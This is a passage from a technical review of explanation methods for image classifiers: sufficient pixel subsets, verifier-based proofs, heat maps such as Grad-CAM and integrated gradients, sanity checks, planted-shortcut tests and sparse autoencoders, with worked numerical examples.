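An image with 95 per cent of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set, so the model's confidence in it may be meaningless. In one of the paper's comparisons, an Inception v3 trained on complete ImageNet photographs classified only 0.75 per cent of images correctly when it received a random tenth of their pixels. A new copy trained on such masked images scored 64.5 per cent. The remaining pixels were therefore enough to classify most of the images, and the first copy failed because it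 had not been trained on masked ones. A model this unreliable on masked images may also be far too confident about some of them, and backward selection searches for those images.

Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain real statistical patterns. They trained new ResNet-18s on only 5 per cent of the pixels in each training image, and these networks correctly classified 95.0 per cent of the corresponding test subsets. The original network's confidence in the subsets is therefore not just an accident of that network. But the new networks scored just 21 per cent on complete images, so they had learned something different from the original. Their success does not show that the original network uses the same pixels when given the whole image.

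When the team trained and tested networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing, the sufficient subsets grew, which is consistent with the concern about unfamiliar images. The team suggests that the missing pixels disrupt misleading patterns. The networks may also have become less erratic when pixels are absent.

A separate problem is that the choice of pixels may itself reveal the category. Suppose a program keeps pixels from the left half of every cat picture and the right half of every dog picture. A new network could score 100 per cent from the positions alone, even if the pixel values contained no information about cats or dogs. Backward selection is a less obvious case, but it also uses the original model's predicted category to decide which pixels to keep, in both training and test images.

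If the selection reveals the first model's answer, new networks should match that model's accuracy, regardless of their own ability. The table shows the percentage of test images that networks classified correctly from each model's 5 per cent subsets.

| Model that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New networks of other types, trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5 | ResNet-18: 92.5; VGG16: 92.5 |
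| ResNet-18 | 94.8 | ResNet-20: 94.9; VGG16: 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.3 | ResNet-20: 92.1; ResNet-18: 92.6 |

With complete images, ResNet-20 scores 92.5 per cent and ResNet-18 scores 95.2. Given only the twentieth of each image that the other network had selected, ResNet-20 rose to 94.9 per cent and ResNet-18 fell to 92.5. A network should not do better with a twentieth of the image than with all of it, unless the choice of pixels itself carries information. The scores fit better with new networks learning to infer the first model's answer from its choice of pixels than with the interpretation of Carter and colleagues, who take the successful transfer as a sign that the subsets hold valid signals for any architecture.

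Painting all the kept pixels white would show how much of the answer comes from their positions. Running the search on test images for the model's second-choice category would also help. If the new network then predicted that category, it would be relying on which pixels the search selected.

A random selection of pixels can't reveal the category, so it gives a cleaner estimate of how much category information a sparse image contains. ResNet-18s trained and tested on a random 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 pixels reached 51 per cent accuracy. On ImageNet, a random tenth of the pixels gave 64.5 per cent, not far below the 71.4 per cent from the selected tenth. A tenth of an ImageNet picture is still about 8,900 pixels, as many as in a square thumbnail 94 pixels wide, so good accuracy is less surprising than "90 per cent missing" suggests.

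Carter and colleagues give an example from a newer architecture, a vision transformer, in which the sufficient pixels look just as meaningless. Kelly and Chockler found sufficient sets that covered about 4 per cent of the image on average for a ResNet-50, a MobileNet and the vision transformer Swin-T. But their sets only have to keep the right category ranked first, at any level of confidence. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with 60 per cent confidence, and the sufficient set kept that label with only 4 per cent confidence. Their results therefore show that small sufficient sets also occur in a transformer, but not that the transformer is confident about them.

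### The smallest picture a person can recognise

People can also recognise objects from very little visual information. Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked for minimal images, which are crops that people recognise but that become unrecognisable when slightly smaller. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) describes a search that began with the full object. If at least half of the participants recognised it, the researchers tested slightly smaller crops, then repeated the process with every crop that passed. A crop was minimal if it passed but none of its smaller versions did. Some minimal images were only about 10 by 10 pixels.

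Ullman and colleagues reported that neural networks could not recognise people's minimal images, and that the networks' accuracy declined gradually where people's fell sharply. This made the sharp drop seem specific to human vision. Srivastava and colleagues then searched for the networks' own minimal images and found that the networks' accuracy dropped sharply there too.

They ran every square crop of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs through VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, then checked whether the answer changed between right and wrong when the crop moved by one pixel or its sides shrank by two pixels. They counted a crop as fragile if at least one such change reversed the result. For ResNet, almost 8% of crops a fifth as wide as the image were fragile, as were almost 2% of crops four-fifths as wide. Under a stricter definition, closer to the one used for humans, every way of shrinking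 the crop had to reverse the result. About 0.4% of the small crops met it.

A square image 224 pixels wide has about 32,000 positions for a crop of the smaller size, so 1 in 250 would still be more than 120 crops. People can't be shown all 32,000, and the human search follows only a few branches down from the full object, so it misses any fragile crop that lies elsewhere. It also records the share of a group that recognises each crop. If one participant fails after a small change and another succeeds, that share stays the same. Results from a single network involve no such averaging.

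Part of the gap therefore comes from the procedure. Srivastava and colleagues report that people recognise both images in a network's fragile pair at similar rates. This suggests that people really are more stable, but these rates are also averages over people. A closer comparison would run the human search with the same crops and stopping rule, but with a group of separately trained networks in place of the people.

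The same reasoning applies to people's score of 19.2 per cent on the CIFAR-10 pixels, because backward selection chose those pixels for the networks, just as Ullman and colleagues tested networks on crops chosen for people. Even another ResNet-18 scored only 25.8 per cent. The type of search also matters. A crop keeps neighbouring pixels together, while backward selection can scatter its few pixels across the image and destroy every outline. To find out how little of an image people need, a researcher would have to choose the pixels based on people's answers.

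### Proving that nothing else matters

Masking tests one replacement at a time, but a program called a neural network verifier can cover infinitely many at once. It takes a network, a range of permitted inputs and a forbidden result, and tries to prove that no permitted input leads to that result. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier to find sets of pixels that are provably sufficient. The permitted inputs keep the pixels in the set unchanged but let every other pixel vary by up to a small amount, $\epsilon$. The forbidden result is any change of category.

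One way to construct such a proof is to push ranges through the network in place of single numbers. In the paper's example, a network has three inputs with the values 0, 1 and 1, and it chooses class 2. The second and third inputs stay at 1, while the first may be anything from 0 to 1. A unit in the next layer has weights of 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between

$$2 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3 \quad \text{and} \quad 2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$$

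The other units get ranges in the same way. At the output, the class 1 score lies between 15 and 22 and the class 2 score between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the network always predicts class 2, and the second and third inputs are sufficient for that prediction.

To find a minimal set, the program starts with every pixel and tries to release them one at a time. It releases a pixel for good if the verifier can still prove that the decision holds, and otherwise keeps it. This takes one proof attempt per pixel, and the worst-case time for an exact proof grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Here too, the order affects the size of the set. On a network for handwritten digits, trying the least sensitive pixels first gave sets of 153 pixels on average, compared with 231 when the program went through the image in order.

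Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging units that behave alike, an approach called abstraction. The resulting smaller network outputs ranges, each of which is guaranteed to contain the original network's true output. If the ranges don't overlap, the proof also holds for the original network. If they overlap, the result is inconclusive, since the ranges may simply be too wide. In a simplified version of the example, merging all three middle units gives ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59 when only the third input is fixed. These ranges overlap, so the result is inconclusive even though the third input is sufficient.

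The program then takes an input for which the smaller network's proof fails and runs it through the original network. If the original changes its answer, the pixel has to stay in the set. If not, the program splits some of the merged units again, which is called refinement. In the example, keeping one of the three units separate narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, and the proof succeeds. The program can settle most pixels with a fraction of the units, starting at 10 per cent.

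| Images | Largest permitted change, $\epsilon$ | Average time, original network | Average time, abstraction and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.01 | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.01 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

These networks are small. The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 units, and the others each have two convolutional layers followed by a few ordinary ones. The images are at most 32 pixels wide. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

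The permitted changes are also tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard image file stores pixel values in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.01 is between two and three steps, and a change of 0.001 is less than one. The proof therefore doesn't apply if a sofa hides the rest of the cat, or even if the light changes noticeably.

The size of a provably sufficient set also depends on how much the other pixels are allowed to change, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the image the network needed. With the digits, the average set grew from 59 pixels to 219 as the permitted change rose from 0.007 to 0.012. If a network keeps its decision when every pixel varies by $\epsilon$, the empty set is sufficient, even though the network still needed the image. A small set therefore mainly shows that the network is robust to small changes.

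Bassan and colleagues checked subsets chosen by an older method, sufficient input subsets, and found that only 22 per cent passed the proof for digits, 6 per cent for traffic signs and none for CIFAR-10. They conclude that such methods usually fail to provide sufficient explanations. However, the older method chose subsets that keep the prediction the same under one large change, the replacement of everything else with a fixed value, while the proof requires the prediction to stay the same under every small change. A subset can pass the first test and fail the second, so these results do not show that the older method fails by its own standard.

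A minimal set isn't always the smallest one either. In the toy model, the ears and whiskers form a minimal set because neither can be removed, but the bowl alone is a smaller set. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that finding the smallest set in a general network can take a number of proofs that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They make an exception for models that compute a separate function of each input and add the results.

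The earlier additive cat model shows why a smallest sufficient set is easy to find when contributions simply add. Its log-odds were 2, with the ears contributing 2, the whiskers and the bowl 1.5 each, and the fur 1. If each cue outside the set may be present or absent, the cues to fix first are those whose loss would lower the total most. With the ears and whiskers fixed, losing the other two takes the total down to −0.5, so two cues are not enough, and no other pair does better. Fixing the bowl as well keeps the total at 1 or above. The program can sort the inputs by how much their loss could lower the total, and then needs only a few proofs to find how many it must fix. However, an additive model of single pixels can't respond to an edge, because an edge is a relation between pixels.

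### Explanations from masking alone

Kelly and Chockler's black-box program, ReX, works on ordinary ImageNet classifiers because it only needs to submit images and read the outputs. It masks parts of a photograph to estimate how much responsibility each pixel has for the label, then ranks the pixels by responsibility. Starting with the highest-ranked pixels, it adds them to a blank image while removing them from the photograph.

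A set of pixels is sufficient if adding it to a blank image produces the original label. The pixels are necessary, as a set, if removing them all from the photograph changes its label. Kelly and Chockler call a set that meets both conditions complete. In the toy model, the bowl and the ears form a complete set, since the bowl is enough for "cat" and the remaining whiskers are not. The ears and whiskers don't, because removing them leaves the bowl. A complete set therefore has to include the bowl, which a merely sufficient set might omit, hiding the model's use of it.

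The label a model assigns after the removal can suggest which features it had relied on. When the program removed the complete set from a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet-50 classified the image as "guenon", another monkey. Kelly and Chockler infer that the model used the removed muzzle to tell the two monkeys apart. For a washbasin, the label changed to "toilet seat".

Computing all the sets took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and 16 for Swin-T. It is this fast because, at each step, ReX tests only one way of filling the rest of the image, with every masked value set to zero. The paper proves that its causal explanations are equivalent to the provable ones from logic, but this holds for the ideal definition, which covers every permitted filling. It also proves that exact answers are intractable in general, so ReX approximates them.

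Testing a set of pixels with a single filling for the masked area can miss failures. In one photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet-50 to answer "ladybug" when everything else was masked. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to "eft", a young newt, and the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug". A set that is sufficient on a blank background may therefore fail when more of the real object is visible, so an auditor who reports such a set should name the background.

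The method also assumes that each pixel can change independently of the others, but in a photograph the whiskers and the muzzle are either both visible or both absent. Masking only one of them tests the model on an image that a camera would not produce. The result still describes the model's behavior, but it may have little to do with the photographs the model will process in use.

The sets that kept the label covered about 4 per cent of the image on average, while complete sets that also reproduced the original confidence covered about 53 per cent. Some of the additional pixels lower the confidence. In the washbasin photograph, a complete set gave 76 per cent confidence, and adding more pixels from the same picture lowered this to the original 60 per cent.

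### Training a model to use more cues

Small sufficient sets can also reveal that a model has learned too few cues. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a swan, which a model should recognise from its head, its neck or its wings. A model that depends on the head alone fails when the head is out of view.

Their training method looks for the regions whose removal moves the model towards a particular wrong answer, such as from "goose" to "coot". It fills these regions with a mixture of blurred, coarse and average content, then adds the altered picture to the training data, still labelled "goose". With a CLIP vision transformer, they report gains of 5.7 per cent on ImageNet and 18.0 per cent on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

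Such training should increase the number of sufficient sets for each image. This helps the model recognize a cat half hidden by a sofa, but it also means that an auditor learns less from any one set about which others would suffice.

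## Heat maps of influential image regions

A heat map gives every region of a photograph a score for its estimated influence on one category's logit, and shows the scores as colours over the photograph. A search for a sufficient set, by contrast, only sorts pixels into those inside the set and those outside it. In a heat map for the cat behind the sofa, the ears might be red, the food bowl orange and the wall blue. The meaning of the colours depends on how the method computes the scores.

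### Three ways to compute a map

To make an occlusion map, the auditor covers one square of the photograph at a time, runs the model again and records how far the logit falls. If the "cat" logit is 5 for the whole photograph and 3.5 with the bowl covered, the bowl's square scores 1.5. Squares 32 pixels wide divide a 224-pixel photograph into 49 regions, so the map takes 50 runs, including one on the original. Each score is a measured effect, but it depends on the size of the square and on what replaces the covered pixels.

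Grad-CAM needs only one run and one backward pass. It uses the last convolutional layer, where a ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps of seven by seven activations. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $z$ is the "cat" logit, the method computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

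The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect on the logit of a small increase in map $k$. Suppose a map that responds to ears has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to bowls has a weight of 0.2. A position where the ear map has an activation of 4 and the bowl map has an activation of 0 then scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, while a position where only the bowl map is active, at 5, scores 0.2 × 5 = 1. The method enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph, assuming that each activation reflects what is at the corresponding place in the image.

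Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, scores individual pixels. It compares the photograph $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and fades the photograph in from the baseline. At each stage it computes the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to each pixel, then averages these gradients and multiplies by the pixel's total change:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

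The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Because of the first factor, every black pixel scores zero when the baseline is black, so the map can leave a black cat's fur blank even if the model depends on it.

### How an interaction becomes two scores

Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ for the ears and $x_2$ for the whiskers, each 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. It needs both, so its output is $f = x_1x_2$. The photograph is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which gives

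$$\text{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same calculation gives the whiskers ½. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but neither cue produces half the output on its own. With only the ears visible, the output is 0. Other ways of combining the cues give the same scores:

| How the cues combine | Function | Integrated gradients, each cue | Occlusion, each cue |
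|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | $x_1x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each adds half | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |

Integrated gradients can't tell these models apart. Occlusion can, but it gives both cues a score of zero when either is enough.

The way integrated gradients splits credit between cues can also depend on the model's output for partly faded images, even if those images don't matter to the audit. For example, the functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how visible the ears and whiskers are, agree whenever each cue is fully visible or fully hidden. Yet integrated gradients credits the two cues equally for the first function, and gives the ears ⅔ and the whiskers ⅓ for the second.

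The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes another property of integrated gradients, implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs for every possible input get identical scores. The map therefore shows how pixels affect the output, but cannot show whether the model reached that output through a feature for bowls or one for kitchens.

### Randomisation checks

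A program that only traces edges would outline a cat in a photo convincingly without using the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps for this fault by replacing a trained model's weights with random values, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. A map that explains what the model learned should then change. In a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for example, the gradient with respect to the inputs is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. The researchers also compared the maps of a model trained on correct labels with those of a model trained on shuffled labels.

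The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a saliency method passes the weight-randomisation check depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its model's layers, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that they show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong region.

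### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested heat maps on models with known shortcuts. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background as a cue in one category of training images. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other categories changed the model's answer to the cue's original category more than 85 per cent of the time. Normal models switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

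The team then compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for images that contain the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
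|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps marked the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and the plain gradient marked it more strongly when the model ignored it. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. The maps did better on the hand X-rays, but all the methods did poorly with the blurred background.

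An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, and no map of those images can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut models and normal models on such images. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.32 to 0.42, a range they classify as mostly weak, so the maps differed. But an auditor has no normal model for comparison, and the maps of two separately trained normal models might differ as much.

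They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. For a model that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The median with maps was still 3 among participants whom the researchers had warned about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only among warned participants who saw scores for named concepts, including the planted cue.

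*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same situation and suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

### An impossibility theorem

The problem with integrated gradients in the two-cue example is an instance of a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

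Suppose an image has one pixel with a brightness of 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the model's output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual brightness. Completeness fixes the pixel's score at 1, however the output changes in between. If the output rises steadily through 0.5, brightening the pixel further would raise it. If the output climbs to 1.4 at a brightness of 0.4 and then falls, passing 1 at 0.5, brightening the pixel would lower it. If the output reaches 1 at 0.4 and stays flat, small changes to the pixel would have no effect.

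The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any score and any behaviour near the image, some model has both. So a user who relies only on the score to decide between two such behaviours can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss. The test's worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave one way near the image and another way further from it, as the class of ordinary neural networks is.

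The theorem concerns what a score guarantees across all models in the class, so some maps may still be accurate, and training may favour models for which the scores are informative. The scores are correct for linear models. The plain gradient gives the right answer for very small changes to the image, although complete and linear methods still may not. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion or Grad-CAM because their scores need not add up to the change in output. In the two-cue example, the occlusion scores added up to 2, 1 or 0, while the output rose by 1 each time.

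Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether heat map methods could show, for trained networks, if brightening a pixel would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. On three collections of small images, integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the image, all did about as well as guessing. The experiments tested single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so they are weaker evidence about whether a map can pick out a food bowl.

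Running a model about 20,000 times is enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in ten watermark pixels can move its output by more than 1 per cent. The test detects over 90 per cent of the models that are this sensitive and raises no false alarms. This guarantee holds if the output never changes by more than the input does.

### When the evidence is somewhere else

Grad-CAM builds its map from positions in a late layer, and by then a network has moved information between positions. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how well the activations at one part of an object predict attributes of its other parts. They averaged vision transformers' activations over one part, such as a bird's head, and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes of every part from them. Part specificity is how much better an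 attribute's own part predicts it than the other parts do, measured in average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

Low specificity could just mean that the parts resemble each other, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. The team therefore repeated the test with attention confined to one part at a time, so no information could pass between parts.

| Model | Birds, normal attention | Birds, confined | Faces, normal attention | Faces, confined |
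|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |

With normal attention, the wrong part of a face predicted an attribute almost as well as the right part. Leakage may not explain the whole gap between normal and confined attention, because the confined version also uses a class token instead of an average over patches.

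If a map drawn from late activations highlights a bird's beak, the evidence at that position may have come from the wings. The experiment shows that this information is present there, but not that a classifier uses it. Covering the beak in the photograph avoids the problem because it changes the pixels before any information has spread.

The same concern applies to RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest X-rays. The image region that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists marked in 53 per cent of cases on average. Confining the model's attention raised this to 62 per cent.

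### Planted shortcuts for concept scores

Concept attributions score something a person can name, such as "smiling", instead of a location. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) computes them with a form of occlusion. A vision-language model finds the 50 images that best match the concept and locates the matching patches. The program then hides those patches and records how far the classifier's probability falls.

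To test their method, Tokas and colleagues trained 11 classifiers, adding a coloured block to a different share of the training images for each, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Each category had its own block colour, so as the block becomes more common, a classifier can rely on it instead of real concepts, and the scores for real concepts should shrink. The correlation between these scores and the classifiers' reliance on real concepts was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. For TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the activations, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42.

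No method has to score the block itself in this test, so the test doesn't show that any of them would find the shortcut. The test may also favour masking. A classifier that depends on the block may give low probabilities for images without it, which leaves less room for the probability to fall when the program hides a concept.

### Training for better-looking maps

If a heat map highlights the background, developers can train the model until its maps highlight the object instead. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) asked whether this training changes what the model relies on. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image.

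Some of the training methods penalised heat maps that highlighted areas outside the clothing. Another method, Sufficiency, did not use the maps and instead trained the model on extra images that showed only the clothing. The team then measured accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

Penalising the maps raised the share of the heat map inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the same images they used to measure these gains, so even the small gains from penalising the maps are probably overstated. Sufficiency worked best for corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less well for colour casts, which remain on the clothing after the background is removed.

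Improving the model did not reliably make the maps more faithful. When the background matched the clothing 95 per cent of the time, Sufficiency made a ResNet-18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, yet all six kinds of map became less faithful in a test that altered the highest-scoring regions first. With the corner square, a combination of methods shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the model's reliance, and the original maps had looked bad only because they correctly showed the model using the square.

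In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues train a model to learn masks that switch off parts of its feature maps before it classifies the image. They report better accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds, and heat maps that fall more on the object. The accuracy gain is evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but the masks are weaker evidence of which image regions it used, because a position the mask keeps may already carry information from its surroundings.

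### Pairing a map with an intervention

A heat map can suggest which parts of an image to alter. If integrated gradients marks the food bowl, the auditor can remove the bowl and, in a separate copy, an unmarked area of equal size as a control. If removing the bowl lowers the "cat" logit more, the bowl affected the output for this photograph, whether or not the map's scores are reliable in general. The auditor still has to test the bowl if the map does not mark it.

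A map can help confirm a suspected shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing it on images that contain the suspected cue, such as a tag, and for the category associated with that cue. Because their maps also marked tags that models ignored, the auditor should then add the tag to images of other categories and count how many answers change. If the tag is easy to add, the auditor can use this count to determine whether the model relies on the tag, without computing a map.

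Finding out how two cues combine takes four runs of the model: with both visible, with each one alone, and with neither. The auditor then computes

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

For the three models that integrated gradients could not distinguish, $I$ is 1 when both cues are needed, 0 when each adds half, and −1 when either is enough. A photograph divided into 49 squares has 1,176 pairs of squares, so an auditor can test them all. A negative value for the ears and the bowl would mean that each partly makes up for the loss of the other, so an ordinary occlusion map would understate both.

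## What intermediate features detect

Covering the food bowl can show that the bowl raises the "cat" logit, but not whether it does so through a feature for bowls or a feature for kitchens. To find out, an auditor has to examine the network's internal activations and work out what each feature responds to. The auditor usually then gives the feature a name, such as "bowl". The name is a hypothesis about how the feature responds to every image the model might receive, but it is normally based on only a handful of images.

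### Naming a single unit

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most. If the top nine all show a bowl on a tiled floor, "bowl" and "tiled floor" are both reasonable names for the unit. The top images also show only one end of the unit's range. A unit that reaches 10 for bowls and 6 for hubcaps may have no hubcap among its top nine, even though its response to hubcaps still affects the next layer.

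Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the guess with a measurement. It uses Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each concept on a list. If $A$ is the set of pixels where the unit is strongly active and $C$ the set of pixels marked with a concept, the overlap score is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

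Suppose a unit is strongly active on 10,000 pixels, people marked 12,000 pixels as "ear", and 6,000 pixels are in both sets. The overlap is 6,000 divided by the 16,000 pixels in at least one set, or 0.375. If that is above a chosen threshold, the unit counts as an ear detector.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method can only use names from its list. If Broden had "cat" but not "ear", a unit for ears might get no name, because ears are a small part of a cat and the unit would overlap poorly with "cat". The paper also objects that the method equates matching a listed concept with being understandable to people.

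Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a unit, without using photographs. A program starts from noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to increase the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. The resulting image can mislead because the search isn't limited to images that resemble ordinary photographs. For example, a unit's activation might reach at most 5 in photographs, in response to ears, but 20 for a fine grating that no camera would record. The search would find the grating, which does maximise the unit's activation but doesn't show how the unit behaves on photographs.

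Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understand units from examples. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They chose correctly more often when the examples were natural images than when they were synthetic.

This kind of test is also flawed, because people can work out what a unit does not respond to and choose by elimination. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with the strongly activating examples replaced by images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

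In the original test, the ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's own baseline, which leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 26.4 for the transformer, and conclude that the ranking reverses. The reversal disappears if the scores are instead measured as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, which is about 57 per cent for both models (23/40 and 26.4/46.4). The control shows that the raw scores can't be compared between models, but not which model has the clearer units.

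### Units that respond to several things

No single label fits a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, such as cat ears and car wheels. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have units by encoding each feature as a direction across several units.

Suppose a network has two units and three features. Ears add (0.8, 0.6) to the two activations, wheels add (0.8, −0.6) and bowls add (−1, 0). The first unit rises by 0.8 for both ears and wheels, so its top images would contain both, and no single word would describe them. The second unit distinguishes the two because it rises for ears and falls for wheels. But the activations can become ambiguous when too many features are active at once. Ears and wheels at strength 1 and a bowl at strength 1.6 add up to (0, 0), the same as an empty picture.

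CNN channels may also mix content in another way. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) projected single late channels of four CNNs back into pixels. Each picture kept the layout of the whole scene, and they differed mainly in texture, colour and which regions were strongest. Some of that shared layout may come from the projection, which passes through the derivatives of all the earlier layers, so the layout is weak evidence about what the channel itself distinguishes.

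### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, an auditor needs a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large set. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this form:

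$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, computes one weighted sum per feature, and ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises

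$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises active features.

The two-unit network shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the encoder weights and the decoder directions are both the three directions above, with $b_{\text{dec}} = 0$, every encoder bias at −0.6 and $\lambda = 0.1$. A patch with ears at strength 2 has activations (1.6, 1.2).

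| Step | With biases of −0.6 | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Sums for ears, wheels, bowls | 1.4, −0.04, −2.2 | 2.0, 0.56, −1.6 |
| Features after ReLU | 1.4, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0.56, 0 |
| Reconstruction | (1.12, 0.84) | (2.05, 0.86) |
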